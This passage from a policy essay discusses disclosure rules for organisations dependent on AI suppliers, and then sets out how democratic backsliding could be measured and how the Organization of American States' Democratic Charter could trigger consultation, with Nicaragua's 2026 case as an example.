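Three American state laws do require disclosure about AI, though from developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly audits from 2028, takes effect on the same date as New York's law. These laws mainly address catastrophic harm from models, and none requires a hospital to report that it could no longer work without a model. A legislature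 could apply similar deadlines and penalties to organisations that use AI.

If a hospital publishes the fact that it cannot manage without its supplier, the supplier can raise its price and an attacker learns where to strike. The public version should therefore give only the result and the recovery plan, and the regulator should receive the details.

A false alarm would most likely come from a bad week, when many staff are ill or new. If each of 200 capable hospitals has a 10 percent chance of failing its yearly drill, about 20 will fail each year. Requiring a second failure reduces this to about two, if the failures are independent. But the second drill is less of a surprise, so auditors should hold it in a different department.

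An operator might evade the drill in a way that looks like good planning, by switching to a second AI supplier. This does protect the operator if the first supplier withdraws, but both suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud company, and a failure there would stop both. Auditors should ask where the backup runs and sometimes switch off both systems.

Disclosure comes too late when nobody is left to teach the work. Suppose 100 employees remember how to run the office without AI, 15 percent of those remaining leave each year, and at least 20 are needed to train replacements. The office can then train replacements for about ten years if it lets people retire, but for much less time if it dismisses them. The doctors in the Polish study had almost 28 years' experience on average, but doctors who train with AI from the beginning may never acquire the skill a drill is supposed to test.

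### Electoral competition and consultation

Political scientists disagree about whether democracy is declining worldwide, partly because they measure it differently. V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts, usually at least five per question, to rate matters such as censorship and electoral fraud. It combines their answers into scores from 0 to 1. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these data to count 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, and 22 where election quality was declining.

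Andrew Little and Anne Meng counted facts that need less judgement, such as whether incumbents lose elections, and found no decline in electoral competition over the previous decade. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, a reply to their critics, they point out that nobody disputed this finding. The disagreement is about what explains it. Experts may have become more pessimistic as news coverage of democratic decline increased, or rulers may be weakening democracy in ways that simple counts miss. Several tests found no growing pessimism among experts, but Little and Meng answer that none examined the particular drift they suspect. They also ask why rulers who have weakened their opponents' rights are not staying in power longer.

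A trigger requires judging a single country, which is harder than estimating a world average. Little and Meng warn against using their index to score countries, and incumbent turnover shows why. If incumbents lose one in three fair elections, the chance of three re-elections in a row is $(2/3)^3$, or about 30 percent, so a threshold of three re-elections would flag many fair democracies. To bring false alarms below 5 percent, the monitor would have to wait for eight re-elections, which takes 32 years with four-year terms. *Hungary election* (Sasipornkarn and Janjevic, 2026) reports that Viktor Orbán won three re-elections before he lost in 2026 and conceded. Turnover alone could not have shown whether those victories were fair.

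Expert ratings react faster but are less precise. V-Dem lowered the American score for electoral democracy from 0.84 in 2024 to 0.74 in 2025, with a 68 percent chance that the true 2025 value is between 0.69 and 0.79. A trigger with a threshold of 0.75 would have fired, despite a roughly 40 percent chance that the true value was still above it. The experts also rate election-specific matters only in election years, so the 2025 score still relied on the 2024 elections. Nord and colleagues describe the electoral parts of American democracy as stable so far, and the largest declines were in limits on the president, civil liberties and freedom of expression. A trigger for electoral competition would need to use the election ratings separately, or it would respond to declines in these other areas.

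Combining the methods is possible. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, use observable facts to estimate the scores that experts would give. The illustration is simpler and relies mainly on four public events:

- The government postpones a national election beyond its legal date.
- The authorities bar a party or candidate that won at least 10 percent last time.
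- The government or its majority dismisses most of a constitutional court or election authority.
- The sitting president gains the right to exceed a term limit.

Expert ratings can also start the response when rulers avoid all four. Democratic Erosion (2025), a guide to these measures, notes that ratings based on judgement are more open to bias, while objective ones can miss erosion that is hard to measure. Requiring two of three ratings to fall would limit the influence of any one group of experts, though groups that read the same news may make the same mistakes.

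The Organization of American States already has a procedure for consultation. Its members adopted the Inter-American Democratic Charter on September 11, 2001, after Alberto Fujimori had gradually made Peru authoritarian. Under Article 20, any member or the secretary general can ask the Permanent Council to assess an "unconstitutional alteration" that seriously damages democracy. The council can try diplomacy and, if that fails or the case is urgent, must call a special session of the General Assembly. Under Article 21, the assembly can suspend a member by a two-thirds vote if it finds that there has been an unconstitutional *interruption* of democracy and that diplomacy has failed. The charter also requires a two-thirds vote to lift a suspension. "Interruption" fits a coup better than gradual erosion, and the charter sets no numerical threshold for an alteration or an interruption.

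The Inter-American Democratic Charter has a mixed record. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, lists preventive missions in Bolivia, Ecuador, Nicaragua and Peru, all at the governments' request. Members of the Organization of American States (OAS) used Article 20 of the charter after the 2002 coup in Venezuela, which quickly collapsed, and the 2009 coup in Honduras. Suspending Honduras did not restore President Zelaya, and the country returned to the OAS in 2011 under a president elected after the coup.

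Governments have been less willing to act against gradual change by sitting presidents. Perina (2016), in *The Inter-American Democratic Charter*, cites their failure to use Article 20 when Nicaragua let its president run for a third term despite a constitutional ban. Americas Quarterly's *Why a Shield for Democracy in the Americas is Under Strain* adds that governments tend to protect their ideological allies and that larger countries have mostly escaped action. It also notes that members took no collective action against Nayib Bukele in El Salvador. Under the illustrative trigger, the dismissal of El Salvador's constitutional judges in 2021 would have led to a meeting within a month. That would have been before the replacement judges let Bukele run again, though a meeting might not have stopped them.

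Nicaragua tested the charter again in 2026, when its government moved to exclude the opposition from elections. The secretary general, Albert Ramdin, wanted measures and not just a condemnation, according to Teletica's *OEA reunirá a cancilleres para abordar veto electoral en Nicaragua* (2026). The Permanent Council approved an urgent meeting of foreign ministers on August 19 (Europa Press' *El OEA convoca a los ministros de Exteriores a una reunión urgente*, 2026), but did not schedule it until September 23. The meeting was set for October 2, 44 days after it was approved. The members could no longer threaten to suspend Nicaragua, because it had left the organisation in November 2023 (Teletica's *OEA convoca una reunión extraordinaria de cancilleres sobre Nicaragua*, 2026).

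A government can therefore evade the trigger by leaving, and a treaty could make this less attractive by keeping the duty to consult in force for several years after withdrawal. A less visible evasion is more likely, in which prosecutors charge the main opposition candidate with tax fraud and an ordinary law bars anyone convicted of it from running. In the illustration, any exclusion counts, whatever the stated reason, so excluding a candidate who really did commit fraud also sets off the trigger. That is tolerable when the response is a meeting at which the government can present its evidence.

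False alarms would come most often from governments that are repairing damage. A new majority may dismiss judges whom the previous government appointed to protect itself, which looks the same on the list as packing a court. An automatic suspension would punish such repairs, so the ministers would first have to ask whether the new judges are independent and whether the next election is still open.

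Consultation can affect an election only while there is still time to change how it will run. If a meeting takes 44 days to arrange, as in Nicaragua's case, and observers need another three months to prepare, the trigger has to fire at least four and a half months before the vote. It would have to fire even earlier to get an excluded candidate back on the ballot. If the government no longer needs the other members' money, trade or recognition, even an early meeting may achieve nothing.
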